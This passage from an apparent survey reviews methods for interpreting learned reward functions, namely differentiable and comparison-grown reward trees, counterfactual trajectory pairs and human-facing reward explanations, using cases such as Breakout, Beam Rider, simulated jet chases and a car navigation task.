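| Tree with interpolation leaves, soft output | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| Tree with interpolation leaves, single-leaf output | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| Tree with multi-class leaves, either output | 71.7% | 79.6% |
| Network | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| Random policy | 7.6% | 7.9% |

The multi-class leaves did badly because they failed to specialise. On the smaller grid, the developers gave the tree the exact rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 as options, but its single-leaf output was always 0 or 3. The interpolation leaves, which interpolated between only the endpoints 0 and 3, settled close to the four true values.

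To interpret the depth-2 tree, Kalra and Brown started from a blank image, switched each pixel on and off, and recorded the change in each node's routing probability. The resulting heatmaps show that the root separates 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s using pixels low in the centre. One node below it distinguishes 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke of the 1, and the other distinguishes 0s from 3s by the cusp in the middle of the 3.

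This procedure gives a nearly global explanation, even though it resembles an occlusion map of one blank image, which would normally be local. Each node computes a weighted sum of pixels before applying the sigmoid, so switching on pixel $j$ changes the sum by the same amount, $w_j$, in every image. The rest of the image affects how much this changes the probability, but not whether the pixel pushes left or right.

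The depth-4 tree has 15 nodes and 16 leaves, and agents trained on its reward did almost as well as those trained on the network's. But Kalra and Brown found it hard to tell exactly how the tree routes digits. Its root broadly separates upright shapes from round ones, but handwriting varies, so the digits 2, 3, 5 and 8 appear on both sides. No single path corresponds to the digit 3, so a reader would have to combine several paths to learn what reward the tree gives it.

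The single-leaf output also matches the preferences less well than the soft output at this depth. It picked the preferred path in 81.8% of held-out comparisons, while the soft output did so in 90.8%. For the depth-2 tree, the figures were 94.1% and 96.5%. Training fits the soft output, and the single-leaf version is a simplification made afterwards. If the agent trains on the soft output, an analyst who reads single leaves is reading an approximation of the reward, much as with a surrogate.

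Even one node of such a tree can be hard to describe, because it draws on many inputs at once. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, measures this with an effective number of features,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j\rho_j^2},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the share of the node's total absolute weight that falls on input $j$. A node that spreads its weight evenly over ten inputs has $N_{\text{eff}}=10$. In trees trained to classify 8×8 images of digits, the average was 45.28 out of 64 pixels. A training term that favours concentrated weights cut it to 9.06, and mean accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.6%. On a set of wine measurements, the same approach cut the average from 8.94 features to 1.54 but lowered accuracy from 100% to 93.9%.

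Yang also applied the term to trees that choose actions in CartPole and a small version of Pac-Man, but not to rewards. Using fewer features per node would clearly help a reader when the features are named quantities such as speed and distance. The benefit is less clear for images, since Kalra and Brown could read their heatmaps only because many weighted pixels together formed the outline of a digit.

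### Building a global account from sorted states

For Atari, Kalra and Brown chose Breakout and Beam Rider, where the player's ship shoots at approaching enemy ships. The input is again a stack of four frames. The trees have three nodes and four leaves, with rewards between 0 and 1, but each node now applies a layer of 7×7 image filters before its weighted sum. The baseline was the same kind of network that T-REX used, and both it and the trees learned from the demonstrations that Brown and colleagues had collected for T-REX.

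With these filters, a node's response to one pixel depends on the pixels around it, so a heatmap made from a blank image no longer describes the node in general. Kalra and Brown were also wary of heatmaps because earlier ones for Atari had given mixed results. They instead used what they call a synthetic trace. They computed the probability of going left at a node for each state in a collection of game states, sorted the states from highest to lowest, and compared those at the two ends to infer what the node was separating. They describe this as a hybrid explanation, which approximates a global one by aggregating individual states.

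A trace is less complete than a CartPole heatmap. It covers only the states in the collection, and its ends show the states where the node is most certain, while the boundary lies somewhere between them. The reader also has to guess which differences between two frames the node responds to. Atrey and colleagues edited the game to test similar guesses from saliency maps, and the guesses often failed. Kalra and Brown did not edit frames to test their interpretations.

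The traces also revealed that some leaves were never used. In Breakout, the two lower nodes sent every state left, so the tree really had one question and two answers. Kalra and Brown retrained the trees with a penalty that pushes each node to use both branches equally. Let $P^i(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ reaches node $i$. The share of inputs going left at that node, and the penalty over all nodes, are

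$$\alpha_i=\frac{\sum_x P^i(x)\,p_i(x)}{\sum_x P^i(x)},\qquad C=-\lambda\sum_i\tfrac12\bigl[\log\alpha_i+\log(1-\alpha_i)\bigr],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and is smaller for deeper nodes. A node that splits its inputs evenly adds $0.69\lambda$. One that sends 5% of them left adds $1.52\lambda$. This is a questionable incentive for a reward, because the events that matter in a game are often rare. A node that correctly picked out the few frames in which the ball hits a brick would incur a large penalty.

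### A reward for missing bricks

In the trace for the root node of the Breakout tree, states with many missing bricks go left and those with few go right. The tree trained with the penalty shows a similar pattern. Both trees reward missing bricks. Kalra and Brown found no evidence that either tree detects the ball hitting a brick, the event that triggers the true reward. They attribute this to causal confusion, in which a learned reward relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Better demonstrations have more missing bricks, so the number of missing bricks predicts which demonstration ranks higher.

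They classify this as silent misalignment too, because an agent has to hit bricks to create gaps. The two rewards still create different incentives. With the single-leaf output, the tree trained without the penalty can return only two values. Once enough bricks are gone, an agent collects the higher value on every step and gains nothing from hitting another brick. If a new wall replaced a cleared one, the agent would have a reason to leave some bricks alone. Neither incentive is likely to matter to an agent that is still learning to return the ball.

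*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* had already provided the same evidence for the Breakout reading by sorting a network's outputs, without a tree. Its appendix includes the states to which the T-REX networks gave their highest and lowest rewards. For Breakout, the highest-reward state had many bricks missing and the lowest-reward state had a full wall.

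### The yellow flash in Beam Rider

In Beam Rider, the traces for the tree trained without the penalty suggested a stranger fault. The root sends states to the left if the agent hits an enemy ship and to the right if it misses. The left node then splits the hits into states in which a shot is about to strike an enemy, which get a reward of 1, and states in which the enemy is exploding, marked by a yellow flash, which get 0.

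Kalra and Brown found that the screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys an enemy and when the player loses a life. The tree had apparently associated the flash with dying, so it gave the same low reward to destroying an enemy, which is how the player scores. The tree trained with the penalty had a similar fault.

They then trained agents for 10 million steps with A2C, another standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives true game scores from ten runs for each reward, with standard deviations in brackets.

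| Reward | Breakout, mean | Breakout, interquartile mean | Beam Rider, mean | Beam Rider, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft, no penalty | 20.2 (34.4) | 12.8 | 237.2 (322.2) | 94.9 |
| Tree, single-leaf, no penalty | 50.0 (105.3) | 16.6 | 189.4 (284.6) | 64.1 |
| Tree, soft, with penalty | 83.5 (130.9) | 29.3 | 39.9 (40.7) | 30.2 |
| Tree, single-leaf, with penalty | 51.5 (100.6) | 15.0 | 107.6 (288.2) | 7.6 |
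| T-REX network | 58.3 (42.4) | 48.9 | 323.1 (335.9) | 254.9 |

In Breakout, one tree reward led to a higher mean score than the network reward, but only because of a few very good results. The network reward led to a clearly higher interquartile mean than the trees in both Breakout and Beam Rider. In Beam Rider, every reward led to a mean score below the demonstrations' average of 686.

Kalra and Brown conclude that the soft output performs best but is harder to interpret, and suggest that the single-leaf reward may be too sparse to learn from. The best tree in each game uses the soft output, but in Breakout without the penalty, the single-leaf output does better on both measures. The standard deviations are larger than most of the means, so ten runs are too few to establish which output is better.

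Kalra and Brown saw the same behaviour in Beam Rider agents across various training runs. The agents moved to one end of the screen and never fired. They avoided being hit but scored no points. Agents trained on the T-REX network did this too.

### Did the tree predict it?

Hiding makes sense if the reward treats every yellow flash as bad, since an agent that stays out of the way and doesn't shoot will see few flashes of either kind. However, the same tree gives its highest reward to states in which a shot is about to hit an enemy, and an agent has to fire to reach them. The fault at this node is therefore consistent with both hiding and constant firing.

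Whether firing or hiding earns more reward depends on the reward for states in which the agent hits nothing. These states presumably go right at the root, and in the tree without the penalty they all reach the same leaf. Suppose that leaf returns 0.6, and an agent that fires gets 1 on half its steps and 0 on the other half. Firing then averages 0.5 per step, so hiding is better. If the leaf returned 0.3, firing would be better, and the misread flash would do little harm. The traces identify the fault, but predicting the behaviour also requires the leaf values and an estimate of how often each kind of state occurs.

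Kalra and Brown make the narrower claim that they could detect the misaligned reward before training, whereas they could not diagnose the T-REX network in advance. They therefore propose reward trees as a kind of debugging tool. Speed is an advantage, since reading three nodes takes far less time than training ten agents for 10 million steps each. The link between the flash and losing a life is also a concrete explanation that anyone can check in the game.

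The comparison with the network is weaker, because Kalra and Brown don't report applying any explanation method to it. They could have sorted game states by the network's reward, or painted a yellow flash onto an ordinary frame and measured the change in reward. The 2019 results for T-REX give some idea of what they might have found by sorting. In Beam Rider, the highest-reward state showed the player destroying an enemy, and the lowest showed the player's ship being destroyed. An analyst would have found both reassuring. This favours the tree, which has a node that separates the moments before and after a hit, while a single ranking by total reward shows only the extremes. But the two studies trained separate networks, and the 2019 network may never have had the fault.

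With PPO and 50 million frames of training, the 2019 T-REX agents averaged 3,335.7 in Beam Rider, more than twice the best demonstration and ten times the T-REX score in Kalra and Brown's table. The same kind of network, trained on the same demonstrations, can therefore produce agents that fire. Either Kalra and Brown's network learned a worse reward or A2C failed to optimise a usable one. Training an agent with A2C on the real game score would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. Kalra and Brown included such a control for CartPole but not for Atari. They also don't report whether hiding earned a higher learned reward than firing, the check Tien and colleagues used to rule out a failure of the training algorithm.

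Kalra and Brown also did not read the trees blind. They knew the true reward in every task, and Brown had co-authored both the T-REX paper and the study of causal confusion, so they knew what kind of fault to look for. In CartPole, they understood the bias in the data before they read the tree. They published no predictions written before training, and they had no sound reward trees for Atari with which to measure false alarms. The three faults they found also differed in severity, and the trees alone gave little indication of which would be serious. The CartPole fault did no harm until the starting position changed, the Breakout fault had no visible effect on behaviour, and the Beam Rider fault accompanied a complete failure to play.

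### Later trees for policies and language models

Kalra and Brown suggested distilling existing reward networks into trees, starting with networks already known to cause unwanted behaviour. A distilled tree would be a surrogate, so it could miss rare faults. But the tree and a set of saliency maps would explain the same function, which would allow the comparison missing from the Beam Rider study.

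The closest work since then distils policies. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) turns a trained heating controller into trees with between 3 and 31 nodes. Training all the nodes at once is unstable because a change near the root can significantly alter what the nodes below it do. Building the tree in stages removed this instability, and given enough nodes, these trees came closer to the original controller's performance than full trees of the same size. Reward trees would probably be unstable for the same reason, so an analyst should train several and check that they make the same splits before relying on one.

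Li (2025) added a depth-3 decision tree to an existing 27-billion-parameter reward model for language models. Li retrained the model's last layer to predict five ratings of a response: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The tree uses the differences between two responses' ratings to predict which response people would prefer. The combined model scored 95.4 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 94.3 for the original.

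Li fitted this tree to human preferences, so it is part of a new reward model and does not explain the old one. A reader can see that the tree splits on helpfulness first and that a difference of 0.03 in the predicted rating is enough to matter at the root. The tree does not explain the helpfulness rating, which still comes from the network. If the network failed to distinguish two things, as Kalra and Brown's tree failed to distinguish the two yellow flashes, the error would appear in the tree as an ordinary difference in helpfulness.

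## Reward trees for a chase task and aircraft handling

Trees are easier to read when each node compares one named quantity with a threshold, such as whether an aircraft is below a certain height. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced a method for growing such reward trees from people's comparisons. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) refined the method and tested it on simulated fast jets. Pilots recognise good handling but often can't explain their judgement, so comparisons suit them better than writing a formula. In these experiments, however, a program rather than pilots compared the flights, using a known true reward, which let the researchers check each tree against it.

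In the chase task, the agent has 20 steps of about a second each to pursue another jet that moves erratically. The true reward at each step is

$$R=-\bigl(|d-20|+10\,\ell+5\,\rho+100\,[h<50]\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the jets, $\ell$ is the angle between the agent's heading and the other jet, $\rho$ is the agent's roll angle and $h$ is its altitude. The bracket equals 1 below an altitude of 50 and 0 otherwise. The tree can use any of 30 features that the researchers chose with help from aerospace engineers. These include all four in the formula, so the algorithm has to find out which ones matter.

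### Growing a tree from comparisons

After each training flight, the program compares it with about five earlier flights, and the algorithm regrows the tree from all the comparisons so far. By the end there are 200 flights and 1,000 comparisons.

The algorithm first estimates a return $g_i$ for each whole flight, without using data on what happened during it. The estimates minimise the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with $g_i$ in place of the summed rewards, so a flight gets a higher return if it wins more comparisons or wins them against higher-rated flights. The algorithm then rescales the estimates and gives them all the same sign. According to *Reward Learning with Trees*, an earlier account of the same experiments, the researchers used negative rewards for a landing task, so that the agent had no reason to delay the ending, and positive rewards for the chase, which always lasts 20 steps.

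Next, the algorithm divides each flight's return equally among its $T_i$ steps. A leaf's reward is the average share of all the steps that fall in it:

$$r_\ell=\frac{\sum_i n_{i\ell}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{i\ell}},$$

where $n_{i\ell}$ is the number of steps that flight $i$ spends in leaf $\ell$. Suppose three flights of 20 steps have returns of 40, 20 and 10, so their steps are worth 2, 1 and 0.5. If they spend 4, 2 and 3 steps in a leaf, its reward is $(8+2+1.5)/9\approx1.28$. This is crude, because the best and worst moments of a flight get equal credit. Bewley and Lecue had tried fitting all the leaf rewards together by least squares, but that gave extreme values to regions that only unusually good or bad trajectories had visited, sometimes for a single step.

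The tree starts as a single leaf. The algorithm considers every possible split (a leaf, a feature and a threshold), counts how many comparisons the enlarged tree would get wrong, and makes the split with the fewest errors. It stops when no split reduces the errors or the tree has 100 leaves. The original method instead chose the split that most reduced the variance of the estimated returns within leaves. Both versions consider one split at a time, so they can miss interactions like the one in the steering reward.

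Finally, the algorithm prunes the tree by removing splits one at a time until only the root is left. From all the trees this produces, it keeps the one with the lowest sum of error rate and a penalty of 0.005 per leaf. An extra leaf must therefore correct about five comparisons in a thousand to be kept. The agent uses the resulting tree on its next flight, planning ten steps ahead with a learned model of how the jets move.

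### The rules of the chase tree

Bewley and colleagues analysed the best of ten trees grown for the chase. It has 17 leaves and uses all four features of the true reward in broadly the right way. For example, its reward is higher when the other jet is closer to straight ahead, and drops sharply below an altitude of 50. The tree's reward has a correlation of 0.903 with the true reward over all steps of the 200 training flights.

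However, the tree has no rule for the ideal distance of 20. Its lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so the ideal position and a near-collision fall on the same side of every distance rule. The researchers suggest that there were too few relevant comparisons, and that choosing more carefully which flights to compare might help. This is plausible because the pruning penalty would remove a split near 20 if it corrected only two or three comparisons. As with the missing position limit in CartPole, a reader can notice the omission only if they already know the rule should be there.

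The tree also uses features that are not in the true reward, such as the jets' closing speed. Bewley and colleagues see this as a sign of causal confusion, but they point out that a penalty for falling behind could also act as helpful shaping. An agent using this tree earned slightly more true reward than one that planned with the true reward, so the tree's faults did no measurable harm in this task.

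### From one flight to the comparisons behind a leaf

The same tree can explain the reward at a single step. The conditions along the path from the root to that step's leaf are the reason for the reward. Bewley and colleagues do this for flight 191, which passes through four leaves in its 20 steps. The reward rises over the first 16 steps as the agent closes to between 43.3 and 73 units from the other jet. The agent then drops below an altitude of 50, and the reward falls sharply. The researchers present the rules in force at each step as a short indented list, which they think could help a trainee pilot see where a flight went wrong.

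A reader can also ask why a leaf has its reward. One leaf for flight below the altitude limit contains 30 steps from four flights. Bewley and colleagues found 49 comparisons between a flight that visited this leaf and one that visited its neighbour on the other side of the altitude rule. In all 49, the program ranked the flight that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf higher. This is good evidence that the leaf's reward should be low, but the 49 comparisons don't fully determine it, because it depends on the estimated returns of the four flights. Those returns also depend on the four flights' other comparisons and, indirectly, on how the flights they were compared with ranked against others.

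Tracing a value back can also expose a mistake. Leaf 13 gives a high reward to a state in which the other jet is more than 73 units away. It contains only one step, from flight 77, which had the eighth-highest true return of the 200. The step received an equal share of a good flight's return, although the state was poor. The split probably survived because isolating this step raised the total for flight 77 and so corrected some of its comparisons. Counting the steps and flights behind each value could reveal such leaves.

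### Why the path cannot contradict the tree

In these examples, the local explanation is one path through the global explanation. The agent's reward comes from following that same path, so the two explanations cannot give different rewards for the same state, though a reader who studies the whole tree may notice different things from one who studies flight 191.

This guarantee applies to paths but not to every local method. A tree's reward is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a saliency map would be blank. Rankings of its features can also differ, as they did for the delivery robot. A path may include a test that has no effect at that state because both answers would lead to the same reward.

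The guarantee no longer holds if the tree only imitates a reward network. Suppose an analyst had fitted the same 17-leaf tree to a network's rewards, with the same correlation of 0.903. The path for flight 191 would still explain the tree's output exactly, but the agent would receive the network's reward, which might have fallen at that step for another reason. The tree would account for about 82% of the variance in the network's rewards, but the path would not show how closely the two matched at any particular step.

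Leaf 13 would also mean something different in a surrogate. In a reward tree, an agent that reaches leaf 13 actually receives the high reward, so the leaf is a fault in the reward. In a surrogate, the leaf might reflect a fault in the network or an accident of fitting the tree, and the analyst would have to query the network to find out which. The analyst also couldn't trace the leaf's value back to individual comparisons, because it is an average of the network's outputs, and each output depends on weights that training adjusted to fit all the comparisons together.

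The chase tree's correlation of 0.903 is with the true reward, so the shortfall reflects a difference between the learned and true rewards, not an error in the explanation.

### The cost in performance

Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on the chase task and two others. In one, the agent turns to follow a jet flying in a straight line, and in the other it approaches a runway. The networks used the same 30 features and the same number of comparisons as the trees. Each score is the true return an agent lost by using a learned reward instead of the true one, as a fraction of what it would lose by acting at random. A score of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the agent did no better than random. The table gives the median of ten runs.

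| Task | Network | Tree, splits chosen by comparison errors | Tree, splits chosen by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The networks did best on every task, but the better trees lost at most 12% of the available return. The newer way of choosing splits helped each time. In the chase, agents using the best tree broke the altitude limit in only 8 of 500 flights. Performance did not drop much for either kind of reward with only a quarter of the data, or with about 20% of the comparisons wrong.

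The gap between the networks and the better trees shrinks from 0.12 for Follow to 0.07 for Chase and 0.04 for Land. The true reward for Follow is a simple weighted sum, while those for Chase and Land have more terms and sudden jumps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as the true reward becomes less linear. This makes sense because a tree can represent a sudden penalty with one split but needs many to approximate a slope. However, the three tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers say the hypothesis needs further tests.

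In Follow and Land, the better trees predicted the program's choices more accurately than the networks did but led to worse flying. This is probably because ranking whole flights correctly does not determine the rewards for individual steps, which the agent uses to plan.

### A car rewarded for facing away from its goal

The chase tree was the best of its group. Bewley and Lecue also printed a tree that failed, grown from human comparisons using the earlier method. A simulated car had 200 steps to drive around obstacles to a goal that appeared in a new place each time. In an online survey, 62 people made 620 comparisons of recorded drives. The resulting tree has eight leaves. The offset is the car's position to the left or right of its initial line of travel, and the bearing is the angle to the goal in radians, with 0 meaning that the car faces the goal.

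| Leaf | Distance to goal | Offset | Bearing to goal | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1.16 | any | any | 0.613 |
| 2 | 1.16 to 5.84 | any | any | 0.047 |
| 3 | 5.84 or more | below −1.64 | any | −0.458 |
| 4 | 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | below −2.15 | 0.149 |
| 5 | 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | −2.15 to −0.676 | −0.410 |
| 6 | 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | −0.676 to 2.18 | −0.050 |
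| 7 | 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | 2.18 or more | 0.254 |
| 8 | 5.84 or more | 1.68 or more | any | −0.565 |

The first two leaves sensibly reward being near the goal. Far from the goal, the tree penalises leaving a narrow corridor and, within the corridor, rewards facing away from the goal. Bewley and Lecue trace both faults to the recorded drives. The car always started facing right, so goals on the right were easier to reach, and most successful drives stayed close to the starting line. They explain in an appendix that many successful drives also began by turning away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while many failed ones drove straight at the goal and got stuck. Every step of a drive gets equal credit, so the steps spent facing away got credit for the later success.

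Two episodes from late in training show how this affected the agent. In episode 950, the car spent 57 steps in leaf 6, 39 in leaf 2 and 104 at the goal in leaf 1, for a learned return of about 63. In episode 975, the goal was behind the car, which spent all 200 steps in leaf 7, for a learned return of about 51. Both were among the top tenth of episodes by learned return. But the environment's reward subtracts 0.05 per step for each unit of distance from the goal, so episode 975 earned at most −58 under that reward.

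The tree shows why the car could gain from facing away, but it doesn't fully predict that the car would settle for this. If the car took 40 steps to reach the goal, received the worst reward of −0.565 on each, and stayed there for the other 160, its total reward would be about 75, which is more than it got for facing away. The agent missed this because, according to Bewley and Lecue, it had learned by episode 50 to avoid leaves 3 and 8, which limited its exploration. It mostly settled for the moderate rewards of leaves 4 and 7. They worked this out after the policy had failed, using the tree and a record of how many steps each episode spent in each leaf.

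### Rewards that were too loose

The same survey produced another fault in a maze with food in one corner. Most recorded trajectories that reached the upper third of the maze went on to the food, so one leaf gave a high reward to the entire upper third. The agent solved most of the maze but had no incentive to reach the food.

Bewley and Lecue then collected comparisons from one person while the agent was learning, so that the person could respond to new behaviour. At first they stopped updating the reward after 100 episodes, and the agent's true return gradually fell as training continued. In a lunar landing game, the tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. In the maze, the highest-reward region extended beyond the food, and the agent sometimes stopped before reaching the food.

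The researchers ran both tasks again with the same number of comparisons spread over more episodes. The new landing tree penalised descending faster than 0.55, and the agent landed more softly. In the maze, the highest-reward region now fit inside the food area, and the agent reliably reached it. They repeated each task only once. One of the researchers gave the comparisons and already knew how the first attempts had failed, so the longer schedule may not explain all of the improvement.

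## How well a reader can predict rewards and behaviour from explanations

In the studies of saliency maps and trees, the people reading the explanations were usually the researchers who had set up the experiment and knew the true reward. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what anyone else would learn. A fairer test is whether a reader who has seen some explanations can predict the reward for new behaviour or what an agent will do. Wehner and colleagues tested predictions of a learned reward, but used a small neural network as the reader. The main studies with human readers used rewards written by researchers instead of learned rewards.

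### Two trajectories from one state

Wehner and colleagues use pairs of trajectories, with the average reward of each, which they call counterfactual trajectory explanations. The alternative trajectories come from running actions in the environment, so they avoid the impossible states that editing by hand can produce. They can also show what a reward encourages over several steps, which may not be visible in a single state. With the lamp reward, an edited state could show that a bright sensor earns 2, but a trajectory would also show the agent fetching the lamp and abandoning its work.

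A method that rules out impossible states can miss faults in a learned reward function. The edit that exposed the fault in CoinFlipGoal removed the goal from the grid. No action in that environment can do this, so a method restricted to feasible trajectories could not have produced the edit.

Averaging the reward over steps makes trajectories of different lengths comparable, but an agent collects the total reward. A three-step trajectory with an average reward of 2 has a total of 6, while a ten-step trajectory with an average of 1 has a total of 10. A reader therefore needs both the averages and the lengths to tell which behaviour the reward favours.

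### Choosing which pairs to show

An episode can branch at every step, so the number of possible pairs is very large. Wehner and colleagues took six criteria from research on counterfactual explanations, scaled each from 0 to 1, and combined them in a weighted sum. The last column gives the weights that worked best in their tests.

| Criterion | What it favours | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two average rewards | 0.98 |
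| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and objects in both trajectories | 0.98 |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories | 0.85 |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike earlier ones in length, starting time and which trajectory earns more | 0.58 |
| State importance | Starting states where the policy strongly prefers some actions | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | A counterfactual that earns more than the original | 0.30 |

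The last criterion assumes that a policy trained on the reward would tend to produce high-reward behaviour. This criterion can conflict with validity. A counterfactual that earns 0.4 less than the original has the same validity as one that earns 0.4 more, but counts as less realistic.

State importance uses the negative entropy of the policy, $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$. With four actions, this is −1.39 if the policy chooses evenly and −0.17 if it gives one action a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. (The paper's formula has an extra minus sign, which would favour states where the policy is undecided.)

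To find good pairs, the researchers adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. The search treats every state in the original trajectory as a possible branching point and builds a counterfactual from it one action at a time. Before settling on each action, it repeats the following steps ten times:

1. Select a partial trajectory with untried actions, favouring those that have scored well or that the search has seldom visited.
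2. Extend it by one untried action.
3. Continue with random actions until the episode ends or the search draws a "stop" move, which has a 35% chance at each step.
4. Score the finished pair and use the score to update the estimates for the partial trajectories that led to it.

The search then takes the action with the highest estimate. After trying all the branching points, it returns the best pair.

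To save time, the search ignores any action that the trained policy would choose with a probability of 0.3% or less, so the explanation depends on what the policy has already learned. If an agent trained on the lamp reward had never discovered the lamp, its policy might give switching it on almost no probability, and the search would skip the most revealing counterfactual. The method also takes its original trajectories from a policy trained on the reward, so in this form it can't provide a warning before training.

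Wehner and colleagues compared the tree search with two methods that need less computation. "Deviate and continue" makes three departures from the original trajectory and then follows the policy. The random baseline picks a starting state and all later actions at random.

### A network in place of the reader

Wehner and colleagues used a test environment called Emergency, a gridworld of a burning building with seven people to rescue, a fire extinguisher and obstacles. They trained an expert on the true reward, recorded 1,000 of its episodes, and used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward from them. They then trained a policy on the learned reward, recorded 1,000 of its episodes, and made one pair from each episode.

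The stand-in for a human reader was a four-layer network that trained on 800 of these pairs. It received 46 hand-made features of each trajectory, such as the time spent using an item or the average distance from an object. Let $M(t)$ be the stand-in's prediction for a trajectory $t$, and $R(t)$ the average learned reward. For an original $t$ and a counterfactual $t'$, the training losses were

$$L_{\text{single}}=(M(t)-R(t))^2+(M(t')-R(t'))^2,$$

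$$L_{\text{contrastive}}=\bigl[(M(t)-M(t'))-(R(t)-R(t'))\bigr]^2.$$

If the rewards are 4 and 2 and the predictions are 3 and 1, the single loss is 2 and the contrastive loss is 0, because the predicted difference is correct. The contrastive task imitates how people learn by comparing two cases. The network had a separate output layer for each task.

The researchers then measured the correlation between the stand-in's predictions and the learned rewards on 600 unseen pairs from all three methods. The correlation was highest when the stand-in had trained on pairs from the tree search, significantly lower with pairs from "deviate and continue", and much lower with random pairs. No correlation exceeded 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most about 36% of the variance in the rewards.

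Wehner and colleagues suggest that the shortfall arose because there were too few pairs, the features lost information, or the pairs didn't cover some situations. They also found that the learned reward was noisy, giving different outputs for situations that looked alike. If so, part of the shortfall comes from the reward itself, and no explanation could have been both simple and faithful. An analyst might reasonably treat this unpredictability as a warning about the reward.

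The three methods also differed in ways that make the comparison harder to interpret. The table comes from a separate run in which each pair had its own random weights.

| Method | Average quality score | Seconds per pair | Average length in steps | Average starting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 1.44 | 14.86 | 2.76 | 20.96 |
| Deviate and continue | 1.32 | 5.46 | 4.96 | 20.45 |
| Random | 1.10 | 0.04 | 7.41 | 42.58 |

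Much of the difference in length probably comes from the settings. A 35% chance of stopping at each step gives an average of about 2.9 steps, while the 15% chance in the random method gives about 6.7. The random pairs also started later, when the rewards fluctuated less. If each method supplied a third of the test pairs, two thirds of the test pairs were short and early, which put a stand-in trained on random pairs at a disadvantage. The results show that the choice of pairs matters, but they may not be due entirely to the six criteria.

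To find out which criteria helped, the researchers generated pairs with 30 random sets of weights and trained ten stand-ins on each set of pairs. The weight on validity had the strongest correlation with how well the stand-ins predicted rewards, perhaps because larger differences in reward give a network more to learn from. The weight on sparsity had almost no correlation with success, or even a negative one, although the best set of weights weighted it highly. Wehner and colleagues think this may be a fluke.

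They also warn that people may need short, simple pairs more than a network does, since a person can consider only a few features at once. At one minute per pair, a person would need more than 13 hours to study 800 pairs, and would also have to work out which features to look at. The stand-in's score is therefore best seen as an estimate of how much a statistical learner could extract from all the pairs, given a suitable list of features. The study covers one learned reward in one environment and has no human participants. It also tests whether the stand-in can predict the learned reward, which is easier than noticing where that reward differs from the true one.

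### Explaining a known reward to people

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, planned an experiment with human readers. In their setting, a person teaching a robot could teach better by knowing the robot's current estimate of the reward. They limited the plan to linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features, and listed six kinds of explanation.

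| Explanation | What the person sees |
|---|---|
| Direct reward | Every feature and its weight |
| Feature subset | Only some of the features and their weights |
| Abstraction | Features combined into broader concepts, with new weights |
| Trajectory demonstrations | The best and worst trajectories under the reward |
| Policy summary | The agent's behaviour in a few important states |
| Factored policy | The future reward the agent expects from an action, divided by feature |

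The first three explanations describe the reward's features, while the others show behaviour. Showing the direct reward is a global explanation with perfect fidelity. This is possible only because the reward is a short formula, which a reward network doesn't have.

The plan also included four tests of understanding. In one, people describe in their own words how the robot decides. In another, they pick the relevant features from a list and weight them. The score for both tests is $|H\cap A|/|H\cup A|$, where $H$ is the person's set of features and pairwise rankings and $A$ is the robot's. For example, the delivery robot's reward has three features and three rankings by importance: collision above delivery, delivery above rain, and collision above rain. A person who names only delivery and collision, and ranks delivery first, gets two items right and one wrong. The union contains seven items,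 so the score is 2/7, or about 0.29.

The other two tests concern behaviour. People choose the best of several trajectories, and the score is the share they get right. They also demonstrate the trajectory $\xi^H$ that they think is optimal, with a score of

$$1-\frac{R(\xi^*)-R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)},$$

where $\xi^*$ is the truly optimal trajectory and $R$ is its total reward. If the best trajectory earns 10 and the person's earns 7, the score is 0.7. This measure depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 to both totals leaves the person's choice equally good but raises the score to 0.85.

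Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of features to work better for simple tasks and demonstrations of behaviour to work better for complex ones. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), they reported that participants understood rewards less well and had a higher workload when the rewards had more features. Showing the reward directly was effective for both simple and complex rewards, and abstractions supported understanding better than everything else. These two best approaches both describe features, which contradicts the prediction for complex tasks, at least when complexity means the number of features. Complete or nearly complete information came with a higher workload. Abstractions reduced the workload and got better ratings from participants when the reward was complex.

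The success of abstractions is encouraging for rewards that are too long to list, but an abstraction can hide a fault. If an analyst combines "obstacle ahead" and "brake light on" into one concept, "braking for a hazard", the description becomes easier to remember but loses the distinction that reveals the exploit. An experiment that tests whether readers understand a correct reward would not detect this problem.

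*Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman's 2023 doctoral thesis, describes a wider series of experiments that also varied the number of agents and how many tasks a person had to do at once. The results again showed a trade-off between complete information and workload, and Sanneman stresses that abstractions have to suit the task and the user. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) describes a method for generating abstractions automatically, which aims to keep the most information for the least complexity. Its experiments with people linked complexity to workload and informativeness to understanding.

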